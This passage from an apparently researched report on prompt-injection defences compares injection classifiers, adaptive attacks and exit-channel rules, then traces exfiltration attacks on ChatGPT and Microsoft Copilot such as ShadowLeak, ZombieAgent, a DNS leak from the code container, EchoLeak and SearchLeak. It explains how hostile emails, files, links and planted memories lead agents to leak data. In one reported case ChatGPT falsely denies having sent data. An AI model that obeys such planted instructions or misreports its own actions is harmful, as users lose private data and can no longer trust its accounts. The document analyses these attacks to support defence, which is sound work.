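So a security team would look at more than a hundred alarms for each real attack. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall about a hundredfold, to roughly one in 105,000 harmless messages. At its 1.35% false-positive rate, Chen and colleagues' detector would produce about 13,500 false alarms per million harmless messages. That rate probably overstates the problem for ordinary mail, because their clean pages were mostly copies of pages that had already looked suspicious.

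The researchers collected some 603,000 pages that the browser agent's own classifier had flagged over about a year. They added pages that matched suspicious text patterns, removed duplicates and had three large models vote twice on each remaining page. Only 58,036 pages got the four votes out of six needed to count as containing an injection. Even if the classifier had flagged all of these, at most about 11% of its flags were correct by this standard. The models may have missed some real attacks, and the company may have set the classifier to flag generously, but most of the flagged pages were probably harmless.

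False alarms matter less if the product does something milder than blocking the message. An assistant could still summarise a suspicious email but lose the ability to open links or send anything for the rest of the task. The vendor could then set a lower threshold, because a mistake would cause the user some inconvenience but wouldn't block the message.

### A hundred attempts

Retries work against the vendor too. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

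1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 10 attempts and 63% after 100. An update that halves the chance per attempt to 0.5% still leaves a 39% chance after 100 attempts. To keep that chance below 1%, the vendor would need to reduce the chance per attempt to about 0.01%.

Attempts often aren't independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's success. A classifier normally gives identical text the same score, so if it blocks one copy of an email, it will block all hundred. Some tasks may also be impossible however often the attacker tries. But an attacker who learns from each failure can improve much faster than the formula predicts.

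Chen and colleagues' results show both errors. They gave an automated attacker up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks. The first attempt used an injection from their collection, and after each failure a language model revised the injection based on the agent's response. The agents had no separate classifier in front of them.

| Agent's model | Success of the original injection | Prediction for 64 independent attempts | Actual success within 64 attempts |
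|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 32% | 95% |

The prediction assumes the first success rate applies equally to every task. The prediction is far too high for Sonnet 5, presumably because on many tasks every revision of the attack failed, and far too low for the other two models, because revising the attack helped so much. All three models looked safe against the original injections, which succeeded about 2% of the time or less, but a vendor could have learned almost nothing from those rates about how the models would do against a persistent attacker.

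The attacker's goal also mattered. Against Sonnet 5, the adapted attacks succeeded on 41% of tasks that only required changing the answer, but on 8% of those that required the agent to change something in an application. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 81% and 29%.

### Attacks designed for the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of filters against this kind of attacker. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. By adapting their attacks to each defence, the researchers achieved success rates above 90% against most of the 12.

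Four of the 12 were filters that screen text for injections. The researchers tested them on 80 scenarios from the AgentDojo benchmark. An automated search proposed an injection, ran it against the agent, and used the result to write better ones, for up to 800 attempts per scenario. It also received the filter's score and verdict each time. These are the results with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent:

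| Filter | Benchmark tasks completed | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive search | Median attempts to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |

PIGuard stopped the fixed attack every time, but the search still succeeded in 71% of scenarios. A vendor that tested only the fixed attack could have announced a complete fix. PIGuard also made the agent much less useful, as it completed only 39% of its tasks. PromptGuard left the agent almost as useful as before but stopped few attacks of either kind.

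Many of the successful injections presented the attacker's action as a routine step in the user's task. Nasr and colleagues argue that the filters couldn't have flagged such text, especially out of context, without also flagging harmless text far more often.

Real attackers usually can't read a filter's scores, so the search results are probably somewhat pessimistic. But the team also ran a public contest with more than 500 participants, who could watch the agent work but didn't know whether a defence was present. In the 29 scenarios where the researchers could compare the two methods, at least one participant succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. The contest's $20,000 in prizes motivated participants, but an attacker after a company's bank details would be motivated too.

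The models are now more than a year old, and the results varied by model. With GPT-5 Mini as the agent, the fixed attack never succeeded, with or without a filter. The search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a filter, 75% with PromptGuard and 49% with PIGuard. Adding PIGuard to a more resistant model therefore helped, but the search still succeeded in about half the scenarios.

Other studies mostly support this. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises an earlier evaluation by Zhan and colleagues, in which adaptive attacks beat each of the eight defences tested more than half the time. It adds that a detector with a 10% better benchmark score is typically not measurably harder to evade. *AlignSentinel* (2026) is an exception, reporting that adaptive attacks only slightly increased the number of injections its new detector missed. That result is encouraging, but the detector's own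 developers ran the test, and most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also looked strong in their developers' tests.

### Checking the input or checking the output

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the security-testing company Swept AI, compared filters on incoming text with a check on the model's output. They put three secrets, including an access token, in a model's system prompt and had an automated attacker try to extract them by messaging the model directly. This was direct injection, unlike the inbox cases. Both the attacker and the target used Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters off. The attacker sent 10 messages per round and learned from the replies.

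The input filter combined a list of suspicious patterns with a second model that screened each message. It failed in round 39, after fewer than 400 messages. Defences that relied on instructions to the model lasted between 49 and 277 rounds. Most had looked much better in a first test of 25 rounds. When they failed, they usually went from leaking almost nothing to leaking nearly everything in a single round.

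The output check was a few lines of ordinary code that blocked any reply containing text from the system prompt. With the check in place, the study recorded no leaks in a reported 15,000 attacks, although the six runs of 5,000 it describes would make 30,000. It may have missed some leaks, because the researchers searched for exact text, much as the check did. A reply that paraphrased or encoded a secret would have passed the check and gone uncounted. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a second check for such replies.

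Their data also suggest that several imperfect defences together can hold out for much longer than one. When they used everything except the output check, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the worst leak scored 0.10 on a scale where each secret counted for 0.30. Fragments of the instructions got out, but none of the secrets did. However, that was a single run against one model, and Nasr and colleagues found that stacking several filters didn't stop their attacks.

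### What a classifier is good for

Classifiers are still useful. After a researcher publishes an attack, most people who try it will probably copy it or change it slightly, and an updated classifier can stop many of them. The vendor can ship the update while its engineers work on a slower repair to the product. A classifier can also be cheap to run. Chen and colleagues estimate that their text detector costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with at least $19 for the frontier models they tested.

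A classifier also increases the number of attempts an attacker needs to succeed. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median rose from 13 without a filter to between 21 and 46 with one. These medians understate the effect because they leave out the scenarios where the search never succeeded. An automated attacker can easily make 46 attempts, but sending 46 emails to a real company is riskier because each blocked message can raise an alert.

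David C recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls because an attacker will probably have to refine the attack, and the failed attempts may give defenders early warning. This works less well when the attacker can practise on a private account and send only the finished version, though differences between that account and the target's may still cause some failures.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, OpenAI is optimistic that a cycle of finding attacks and countering them quickly can greatly reduce real-world risk over time. That is plausible, since an attack that works for three days does less damage than one that works for three months. But measuring the reduction in harm would take data on real attacks, which OpenAI can collect more easily than anyone outside the company.

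### Whether the risk can ever be removed

In a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its access. Developers can normally fix such a program, but he argues that they may never mitigate prompt injection as completely as SQL injection, because a language model doesn't separate instructions from data. He advises organisations to reduce the risk and its impact, distrust any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and perhaps not use a language model where they can't accept the remaining risk.

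The argument is convincing about hijacking, since no amount of training or filtering can guarantee that the model will never follow a stranger's instruction. But some harmful results can still be prevented, because even a hijacked assistant can't leak an account number through a link if it can't open links. David C seems to accept this, since he recommends using ordinary code to limit what the system can do.

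Studies of adaptive attacks give some support to this distinction. Nasr and colleagues left out designs such as CaMeL because these fix the agent's plan in advance, so the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites results from CaMeL's developers. Their agent completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, against 84% without the defence, and no injection of the kinds CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded.

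Narisetty and colleagues also rightly object that researchers have mostly tested these designs on fixed sets of attacks, the same kind of testing that made the filters look better than they were. They therefore ran an adaptive test on Progent, which checks each of an agent's tool calls against rules about what it may do. With an agent running on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, Progent reduced the average success rate of the benchmark's attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written specifically for Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. The researchers call this one small data point, since they used a weak model and a single attack template. Some attacks also still succeeded. Rules can permit an action that an attacker wants, and a language model writes Progent's rules, so an attacker can try to influence that model too.

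I think David C is right about general-purpose assistants, but too pessimistic about narrower systems if his "never" applies to every kind of harm. Ruling out a specific theft is much harder when an assistant has to read anything and act on it, because the user also wants many of the actions an attacker wants.

Even strict rules depend on correct labels. Most of these designs label everything the user types as trusted, so if the user pastes in a paragraph from a stranger's email, the system will treat the stranger's instructions as the user's own.

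## ChatGPT data leaks: a sequence of fixes and new routes

A strict rule can also leave a gap if it covers only one of the ways data can get out. Between 2023 and 2026, outside researchers reported a series of data leaks in ChatGPT. OpenAI's known fixes were mostly rules restricting how data could leave, not updates to a classifier that detects injections. The fixes, several of them deterministic, stopped the reported leaks, but researchers kept finding routes that the rules didn't cover.

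| Finding | Reported to OpenAI | Exit channel | OpenAI's change | Date of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image leak | April 2023 | Images in answers | url_safe, a check on addresses | December 2023 |
| Trusted redirects | 10 December 2024 | Images and links that pass through Bing | Stronger url_safe checks | Around August 2025 |
| ShadowLeak | 18 June 2025 | Pages opened from OpenAI's servers | No altering of links | Early August 2025 |
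| ZombieAgent | 26 September 2025 | The choice of which links to open | Links in emails open only if already public | 16 December 2025 |
| Code runtime | By early 2026 | Lookups of site names | Lookup channel closed | 20 February 2026 |
| Shared package service | By September 2026 | Data left on an internal service | Service shut down | By September 2026 |
| Lockdown Mode | By September 2026 | Pop-up windows | Two permissions removed | 18 September 2026 |

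The list probably makes ChatGPT look easier to attack than it was, because researchers seldom publish failed attempts. OpenAI says most of the data-theft attacks it knows of fail because safety training leads the agent to refuse. The company may also have retrained models or updated filters during these years without announcing it.

### Images and the url_safe check

In early April 2023, Johann Rehberger told OpenAI that a prompt injection could leak a user's conversation through an image URL. In *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, Rehberger writes that OpenAI had no bug bounty at the time and showed little interest in a fix. Microsoft received the same report about Bing Chat and had a fix in place by May 2023.

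OpenAI released its first fix in December 2023. The ChatGPT website began sending each image's address to url_safe, a checking service on OpenAI's servers, before displaying the image. If the service returned "false", the website didn't load the image. ChatGPT could still show some images from the web, but OpenAI didn't explain how the service decided which addresses were safe.

Rehberger tested the check on the day he noticed it, as he describes in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*. Nine of 36 test addresses on his own site still passed, and he couldn't tell why. Those nine were enough to leak a two-letter word. The iPhone app didn't run the check, so the original attack still worked there. He suggested moving the check to OpenAI's servers, where it would protect every app, and limiting the number of images in an answer.

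### Redirects on a trusted domain

A year later, the security company Tenable found that url_safe always approved addresses on bing.com. Bing's search results link to bing.com addresses that forward the visitor to the listed site. The check approved the Bing address, and the browser then continued to the site. Any site in Bing's index has a link like this, including sites that attackers own.

Bing fixes these links in advance, so an attacker can't add stolen text to them. Tenable still got data out, slowly, by controlling which of several links ChatGPT displayed.

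According to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass*, OpenAI acknowledged the report on 10 December 2024, the day it arrived. Tenable asked for an update six times over the next 12 weeks, then published its advisory with the flaw unresolved. Meanwhile, Rehberger had shown similar bypasses at a security conference. He says the url_safe checks became stronger around August 2025 and stopped his own attacks.

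It is less clear when Tenable's attack stopped working. Tenable's November 2025 post, *HackedGPT*, includes two demonstrations on GPT-5 that used the redirect, but Tenable may have recorded them before OpenAI strengthened the check. Tenable says it worked with OpenAI to fix some of the seven weaknesses and techniques in the post, and that several of its findings remained valid in GPT-5.

One of the seven involved the separation between ChatGPT and SearchGPT, a second model that opened web pages for it. SearchGPT had no access to the user's saved memories or earlier messages, so a hostile page could hijack it but could not steal private data from it. However, SearchGPT's answer became part of the conversation, and on the next turn ChatGPT read it as its own earlier output. An instruction in that answer could then hijack ChatGPT, which did have access to private data. The arrangement resembles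 the dual-LLM pattern but lacks the rule that makes CaMeL work, that the privileged model never reads what the other model returns.

### ShadowLeak

The user's browser sent the data in the leaks through images and redirects, but ShadowLeak worked without it. The security company Radware reported ShadowLeak through Bugcrowd on 18 June 2025.

The attack targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that reads sources for five to 30 minutes and then writes a report. Radware's *ShadowLeak* demonstrates the attack on a user who has connected Deep Research to Gmail and asks it to research the day's emails about a new employee. One email, disguised as notes on a restructuring, leads the agent to find an employee's name and address elsewhere in the mailbox. The agent then opens a URL containing the name and address, which the attacker reads in the server's log.

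Existing controls missed this leak because the data took a different path than in the earlier image leak. In the earlier case, OpenAI's servers sent an answer to the user's browser, and the browser requested the image. OpenAI could stop that leak by having its app refuse to load the image. The user's employer could also stop it, because the request left from an employee's computer and passed through the company's network.

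In ShadowLeak, the agent's browsing tool requested the page from inside OpenAI's cloud, so the data went from the mailbox to OpenAI and on to the attacker without passing through the user's computer. The employer's network equipment therefore had no request to inspect. The app had no image or link to display, so url_safe had nothing to check, and Radware found no comparable restriction on the addresses the browsing tool could open.

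Radware and OpenAI report different success rates for what is recognisably the same email, with the same user request. Radware reports 100% in repeated tests, after several earlier versions of the email had failed, while OpenAI reports that its restructuring example succeeded half the time. Neither company gives the number of trials. Radware had several working versions, so OpenAI's figure may refer to a weaker one, or to a different version of the model.

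OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling Radware, then acknowledged it and marked it as resolved on 3 September. Radware, which sells a similar product, recommended continuous monitoring of what agents do. OpenAI's simpler change, according to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, was to make ChatGPT open links only exactly as it received them and refuse to add anything to them, even when told to.

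ShadowLeak worked only if the agent added the employee's details to a web address, so an agent that follows this rule can't carry out the theft, however the email is worded. Radware doesn't specify whether code enforced the rule or the model had learned to refuse. If the model had learned to refuse, it could still sometimes break the rule.

### ZombieAgent

Radware reported its next attack on 26 September 2025, just over three weeks after OpenAI had marked ShadowLeak as resolved. The attacker's email supplied a set of complete links, and ChatGPT followed OpenAI's rule by not altering them. But the injection made ChatGPT choose which links to open based on the stolen data, so the attacker, who owned the site, could work out the data from the requests it received.

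Bugcrowd reproduced the attack within four days. Four weeks later, after Radware asked about progress, Bugcrowd contacted OpenAI again. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, 81 days after the report. Radware published its account on 8 January 2026, as Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* reports.

Radware also found a gap in the protections for ChatGPT's memory, the feature that keeps facts about a user from one chat to the next. OpenAI had blocked ChatGPT from using memory in a chat once it had used a connected service such as Gmail, presumably to keep a hostile email from planting a lasting instruction. But ChatGPT could still consult its memory first and then use Gmail. A hostile file that the user shared could plant a memory, and that memory could make ChatGPT return to the attacker's email in every later chat.

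In another test, Radware changed the medical history saved in a user's ChatGPT memory, and ChatGPT then gave harmful advice. A rule about links does not stop this kind of attack, because the attack does not need to send data out of ChatGPT.

### Only links that are already public

After ZombieAgent, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from opening links in emails unless they appeared in a public index, according to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* (2026). OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes the general rule, which works as follows:

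1. A crawler records addresses on the public web. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
2. When an agent is about to load an address automatically, the product checks whether that exact address is in the crawler's index.
3. If it is, the agent may load it.
4. If it isn't, the product tells the agent to try another site, or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

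The reasoning is that an address the crawler found independently is unlikely to contain one user's secrets. An address with an employee's name and street added would fail the check, as would a link an attacker had just created for one email.

OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites but rejected it because a link can start on a trusted site and end somewhere else, the weakness Tenable had found. OpenAI also expected a strict list to cause confirmation fatigue by producing frequent warnings.

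By March 2026, OpenAI was using the mechanism, which it calls Safe Url, for pages and bookmarks in the Atlas browser and for searches and pages in Deep Research. When the agent is about to send information from the conversation to a third party, the product either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request.

Embrace The Red calls the rule a significant improvement but warns that it helps only in products whose developers use it. This concern is realistic, since url_safe was missing from the iPhone and Mac apps. OpenAI claims only that the rule protects against quiet leaks through the address itself, and a page from the index can still contain an injection.

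### How a choice can carry information

The index rule checks each address, but some information can still leak through the choice between addresses. For example, an attacker could have one permitted address stand for "yes" and another for "no", then learn the answer to a question by seeing which one ChatGPT requests. Inspecting the addresses would not reveal the answer to anyone who doesn't know the code.

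The same applies to an agent that may open only approved pages. If it can choose among *N* addresses and makes *k* requests, and an outsider can see which ones it makes and in what order, then there are

*N* × *N* × … × *N* = *N*ᵏ

possible sequences, and each one can stand for a different message. With 10 addresses, six requests are enough to distinguish all one million six-digit codes. With 1,000 addresses, two are enough. A single yes-or-no fact, such as whether a company has accepted an offer, needs only one request.

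Judging by these numbers, a vendor gains more from limiting requests than from shortening the list of approved addresses. Cutting the list from 1,000 addresses to 10 only triples the number of requests needed to send a six-digit code. Allowing a single request leaves an attacker at most 1,000 possible messages, which is far too few to send the code but enough to send a yes or no.

Rehberger mostly suggests limiting requests. In 2023 he proposed capping the number of images per answer. In the Embrace The Red post on the index rule, he proposes that an agent shouldn't request an address twice in one session, or should reuse a stored copy of the page. He adds that OpenAI's paper acknowledges that some data can still leak through the choice of public pages. In practice, requests can arrive out of order, which makes the attack harder but doesn't close the channel.

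Any action that depends on private data and has an effect an outsider can observe could leak that data, as links can. The covert channels on Microsoft's list are examples. OpenAI applies this reasoning to connected apps in its advice for Lockdown Mode. FutureFive New Zealand's *OpenAI unveils Lockdown Mode to counter prompt attacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates reading from a trusted app as a medium risk and considers writing to one riskier, because a change leaves an observable side effect. The mere presence of a calendar entry may reveal something to an outsider, even if its title is harmless.

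A product can remove this kind of leak only if private data has no influence on what outsiders see. For example, an agent could choose and fetch all its web pages before it opens the mailbox. Its choice of pages then couldn't reveal anything about the mail, but the agent also couldn't look up a company mentioned in a message, which may be what the user wanted.

### Name lookups from the code runtime

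OpenAI's rules on links address data leaks that occur when ChatGPT opens or displays a link. In 2026, the security vendor Check Point reported a way to leak data that involved neither action.

ChatGPT can run Python code in a container, an isolated environment where it analyses files for the user. OpenAI had blocked the container from connecting to the internet. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports that the container could still use DNS, the system that translates a site's name into a numeric address. The name in a DNS query can carry data, and the query can pass through a chain of servers to one that the name's owner controls. Data from the container reached the attacker's server this way, without a direct connection.

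The attack text arrived as a direct injection. A user might paste in a prompt that a website recommended for better results, or open a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a stranger has configured. In one demonstration, a custom GPT acted as a doctor, and the user uploaded laboratory results. Check Point's server received the patient's name and ChatGPT's medical assessment. When the user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT replied that it hadn't.

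That reply helps explain why other safeguards failed. ChatGPT normally asks for approval before a custom GPT sends data to an outside service. According to Check Point Research, the model operated as if the container couldn't send data out, so it didn't treat the leak as a transfer that it should resist or that needed the user's approval. The researchers could also use the channel to send commands into the container and get the results back, without either passing through the model's safety checks.

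OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem itself. It finished deploying the fix on 20 February 2026, and Check Point published on 30 March.

A second channel from the code containers became public in September. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim's AI Session* (2026) describes how Check Point used it to pass data between two ChatGPT accounts. Containers from different accounts couldn't communicate directly, but they could all leave data in the records of an internal service that supplied software packages. In the demonstration, a hijacked session read the victim's Gmail and left the results there for a session in the attacker's account to collect.

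OpenAI had set up this service so that containers could install software without the risk of direct internet access, according to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*. The attacker needed no outside server, so restricting requests that leave OpenAI's network wouldn't have stopped the transfer. OpenAI has since shut the service down.

### Pop-ups in Lockdown Mode

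Check Point found a way to get data out of ChatGPT in Lockdown Mode, which should have been the hardest version to get data out of. The flaw was in the window where ChatGPT previews web pages it has written for the user. OpenAI fixed the flaw before the press reported it in November 2026.

The preview runs code that an attacker may have influenced, so OpenAI put it in a sandbox, a restricted frame that can't read the rest of the application. OpenAI also intercepted the previewed page's attempts to open new windows. But according to Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations*, the sandbox still allowed pop-ups, and the interception didn't cover a frame nested inside the page. A pop-up opened from that frame ran outside the sandbox, where Lockdown Mode's restrictions didn't apply.

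The attacker first had to get the user to chat with a custom GPT the attacker had built. In ChatGPT Classic, OpenAI's older desktop application, the pop-up opened without a click and could send the user's messages to the attacker's server. Clubic reports this no-click leak only for that application, which OpenAI will close on 30 January 2027. Check Point also showed that the pop-up could display a fake ChatGPT update, but the user would have to click a link to download the malware. TechRadar adds that an attack might also have started from a malicious prompt or a shared chat.

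On 18 September 2026, OpenAI removed the two sandbox permissions behind the flaw. Check Point repeated its test and confirmed that its technique no longer worked.

Lockdown Mode limits or switches off features that OpenAI has identified as ways for data to leave. A page preview mainly displays content, which may be why OpenAI missed this route. The setting doesn't keep injections out of what ChatGPT reads, as OpenAI acknowledges on its help page, so an attacker who finds a route that OpenAI has missed can still use it.

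An attacker can't restore a removed permission by rewording the attack, but a new feature can create another way to leak data. Whenever OpenAI adds a preview, a connector or a service that several accounts share, its engineers have to work out what an outsider could observe through it. Existing rules may not help, because OpenAI wrote most of them for routes it already knew about.

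## Microsoft Copilot and Claude: one weakness, several routes

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found a way to steal a company's data through Microsoft 365 Copilot with a single email. The attack, which they called EchoLeak, got past three defenses Microsoft already had in place: an injection classifier, a filter that removed outside links and images from Copilot's answers, and a list of domains from which the browser could load images.

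### How EchoLeak got past four defences

When an employee asks Microsoft 365 Copilot a question, it searches the mail, chats and documents that the employee can open and adds relevant passages to the model's prompt. Only employees can ask Copilot questions, but anyone can email an employee, so a stranger's text can end up in the prompt alongside internal documents.

The attacker doesn't know what the employee will ask Copilot. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains that Aim Labs wrote one long email covering several common office topics, so that many questions would retrieve some part of it. The attack is called "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open the email or click anything, though they did have to ask Copilot something.

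Microsoft screens incoming text with what it calls XPIA (cross-prompt injection attack) classifiers. The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI. Ravia says such text is inherently difficult, though not impossible, to detect because it could easily be meant for a person. He also attributes the difficulty to a shortage of good training examples.

**Link redaction.** Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a notation for formatting text, and Microsoft removed links to outside sites before the user could click them. But Markdown has more than one way to write a link, and the filter recognised only the usual one. This gap alone let an attacker put stolen data in a link's address and receive it with one click from the user.

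**Image handling.** The filter had the same gap for images, which the browser loads by itself, so the attacker no longer needed the click.

**Approved domains.** The Copilot page has a Content Security Policy (CSP), a list of domains the browser may load content from. The attacker's server wasn't on the list, but some Microsoft services that were on it would fetch any outside address. The first one Aim Labs found, in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal sites and documents, worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. Aim Labs then found one in Teams that required nothing from the employee. The browser requested the image from Teams, as the CSP allowed, and Teams sent a request to the attacker's server at an address containing the stolen data.

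The email also included an instruction not to cite it, so the employee couldn't tell from Copilot's answer where the strange image had come from.

Three of the four defences were fixed rules, and they failed because each covered less than its designers presumably intended. Microsoft could close those gaps in code for every possible email. The fourth defence, the classifier, was probabilistic, so no update could guarantee that it would catch every malicious email.

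Ravia wants a more specific name for this kind of attack, "LLM scope violation", in which an outsider's text directs the model to data the outsider has no right to see. He argues that specific names help people build specific defences, as happened with stack overflows, a type of memory error. Aim sells a product that looks for scope violations, so it stands to gain from the term, but the idea is sound. The idea resembles the privilege rule that David C recommends and the reader tags in CaMeL.

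### What Microsoft repaired

Aim Labs reported the attack in January 2025. According to the academic case study *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Microsoft made initial repairs in April and deployed a fix on its servers in May. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Microsoft described the flaw as "AI command injection" and said it had fully mitigated it. Ravia adds that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected.

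None of these statements identifies which of the four defences Microsoft changed. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft added options to stop Copilot from using outside communications in certain contexts, and began removing the unusual kind of link, along with embedded images, from incoming outside content. Neither claim has much support, because Reddy and Gujral relied on Aim Labs for most of their account, and Ravia's post doesn't describe any repair.

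The second change also wouldn't be enough by itself. In EchoLeak, Copilot's own answer included a link that it had written to contain the stolen data. Cleaning the incoming email could remove a ready-made link, but Copilot could still compose one from a description in ordinary words. To close that gap, Microsoft would have to fix the filter on Copilot's answers, and it may well have done so without announcing it.

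It is also unclear whether Microsoft retrained the classifier, stopped Teams from fetching outside addresses or shortened the list of approved domains. In Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, Johann Rehberger writes that he examined Copilot's approved domains that autumn and still found the list "quite extensive". It included test versions of Microsoft's services, entries that seemed to contain individual employees' usernames, and domains where Microsoft's customers can host their own content.

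### Five later findings in two kinds of Copilot

Rehberger also notes that Microsoft now has more than 80 products called Copilot. The two relevant here are the enterprise version, Microsoft 365 Copilot, and the consumer version, also called Copilot Personal. The consumer version can access the user's chat history and any connected accounts, such as Gmail. Press reports often confuse the two products, but a flaw in one may not exist in the other.

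| Finding | Product | Entry | Exit | Known repair | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Enterprise | An email that Copilot retrieves | An image fetched through Teams | Only second-hand accounts | Reported January 2025, fixed May 2025 |
| Mermaid leak | Enterprise | A spreadsheet that the user asks Copilot to summarise | A link in a diagram, after one click | Diagrams no longer interactive | Public October 2025 |
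| HTML preview | Enterprise | A shared document | A font file that the preview loads | Not described | Reported 16 October 2025, fixed 5 March 2026 |
| Reprompt | Consumer | A link that fills in the prompt | A page that Copilot fetches | Not described | Reported August 2025, fixed January 2026 |
| SearchLeak | Enterprise | A link that fills in a search | An image fetched through Bing | Not described | Public June 2026, after the fix |
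| CoSnitch | Consumer | A link that fills in the prompt and runs it | A page that Copilot fetches | Not described | Reported December 2025, fixed August 2026 |

### Diagrams and previews

Security researcher Adam Logue hid instructions in white text across several sheets of an Excel file, according to Cybersecurity News' *Copilot Prompt Injection Vulnerability*. When a user asked Copilot to summarise the file, Copilot fetched recent emails, encoded them and used Mermaid, a notation for drawing diagrams from text, to display what looked like a login button. The button's link contained the encoded emails, so clicking it sent them to the attacker.

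Microsoft fixed this by removing the ability to interact with dynamic content in these diagrams, according to daily.dev's summary of Logue's post. The fix is deterministic and acts at the point where data leaves, so it stops every theft through a clickable diagram, whatever the spreadsheet contains. Users lose very little. Logue received no bounty because Microsoft 365 Copilot was out of scope at the time.

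Rehberger found the next way to send data out through a feature that displays web pages inside the chat, which he first noticed in September or October 2025. Microsoft had anticipated the obvious attack and removed image tags from these previews, but style sheets can also load outside files, such as background images and fonts. Copilot's list of approved sources for fonts was even looser than the one for images. Users normally had to switch from the page's code to the preview, but the injected text could include an instruction for Copilot to show the preview.

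In one demonstration, a user opened a shared Word document and typed a greeting to Copilot. Copilot then searched the mailbox for a particular email and displayed a preview whose font URL contained the email's text. The method worked in Excel and in both the desktop and web versions of Word. Microsoft took 140 days to fix the vulnerability. Rehberger received a bounty in December, two months after Logue's post.

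Rehberger also planted instructions in Copilot's long-term memory. In the enterprise version, a hostile document could make Copilot remember to leak any password the user mentioned in later chats. Microsoft reported this fixed on 6 December 2025, three months before it closed the font route. In the meantime, an attacker could presumably still have stolen data in a single conversation.

He doesn't know exactly what Microsoft changed about memory, but he suspects it trained the model further and blocked more incoming content. He has better evidence about a related attack, in which consumer Copilot in the Edge browser opened an address containing the user's saved memories. When he retried it a few weeks before his conference talk, Copilot consistently blocked his document. Microsoft told him it had reproduced the attack a few months earlier but could no longer do so.

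If Rehberger is right that Microsoft filtered the document, Copilot may still be able to send data out. He doubts that it checks addresses against a public index, as ChatGPT does. A differently written document might therefore still work, although he doesn't report finding one.

### Links that fill in the prompt

Varonis, which sells data-security products, found three attacks that start with a link to a genuine Microsoft site. The link contains a prompt, which Copilot handles as if the user had typed it. This lets people share useful prompts, but it also gives an outsider's instructions the user's authority. Marking untrusted text doesn't help, because Copilot treats the prompt as trusted.

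The first of the three, Reprompt, affected the consumer version of Copilot. A single click could make Copilot collect the user's name, location and recent conversations and send them out in the addresses of pages it fetched. The Next Web reports that Varonis told Microsoft about the vulnerability in August 2025. *Microsoft Copilot Reprompt Attack Enables Stealthy Data Exfiltration* (Underhill, 2026) covered it on 14 January 2026, after the patch.

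Copilot had a safeguard that could remove sensitive data from an address before fetching it, but according to Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026), it applied only to the first request. When Varonis had Copilot twice fetch an address containing a made-up secret, the secret was missing from the first request but present in the second. Varonis guesses that Microsoft checked only the first request to save time.

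The attacker's server could also answer each request with the next instruction. The original link therefore didn't reveal what the attacker wanted, and software that inspected only the link would have missed most of the theft.

SearchLeak, the second attack, affected the enterprise version's search page. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) breaks it into one injection and two ordinary web bugs:

1. The search page passed the text in the link to Copilot, which followed it as instructions. Copilot searched the user's mail and wrote an answer containing an image, with an email's subject line in the image's address.
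2. Microsoft made such answers harmless by displaying them as plain text, but only once Copilot had finished writing. The browser had already loaded the image while the answer was still appearing. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which of two events happens first.
3. The browser could load images only from approved domains. Bing was one of them, and its image search fetched whatever address it received, including the attacker's.

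A leaked subject line can be serious because many services put login codes there. The search page could also find calendar entries and company files.

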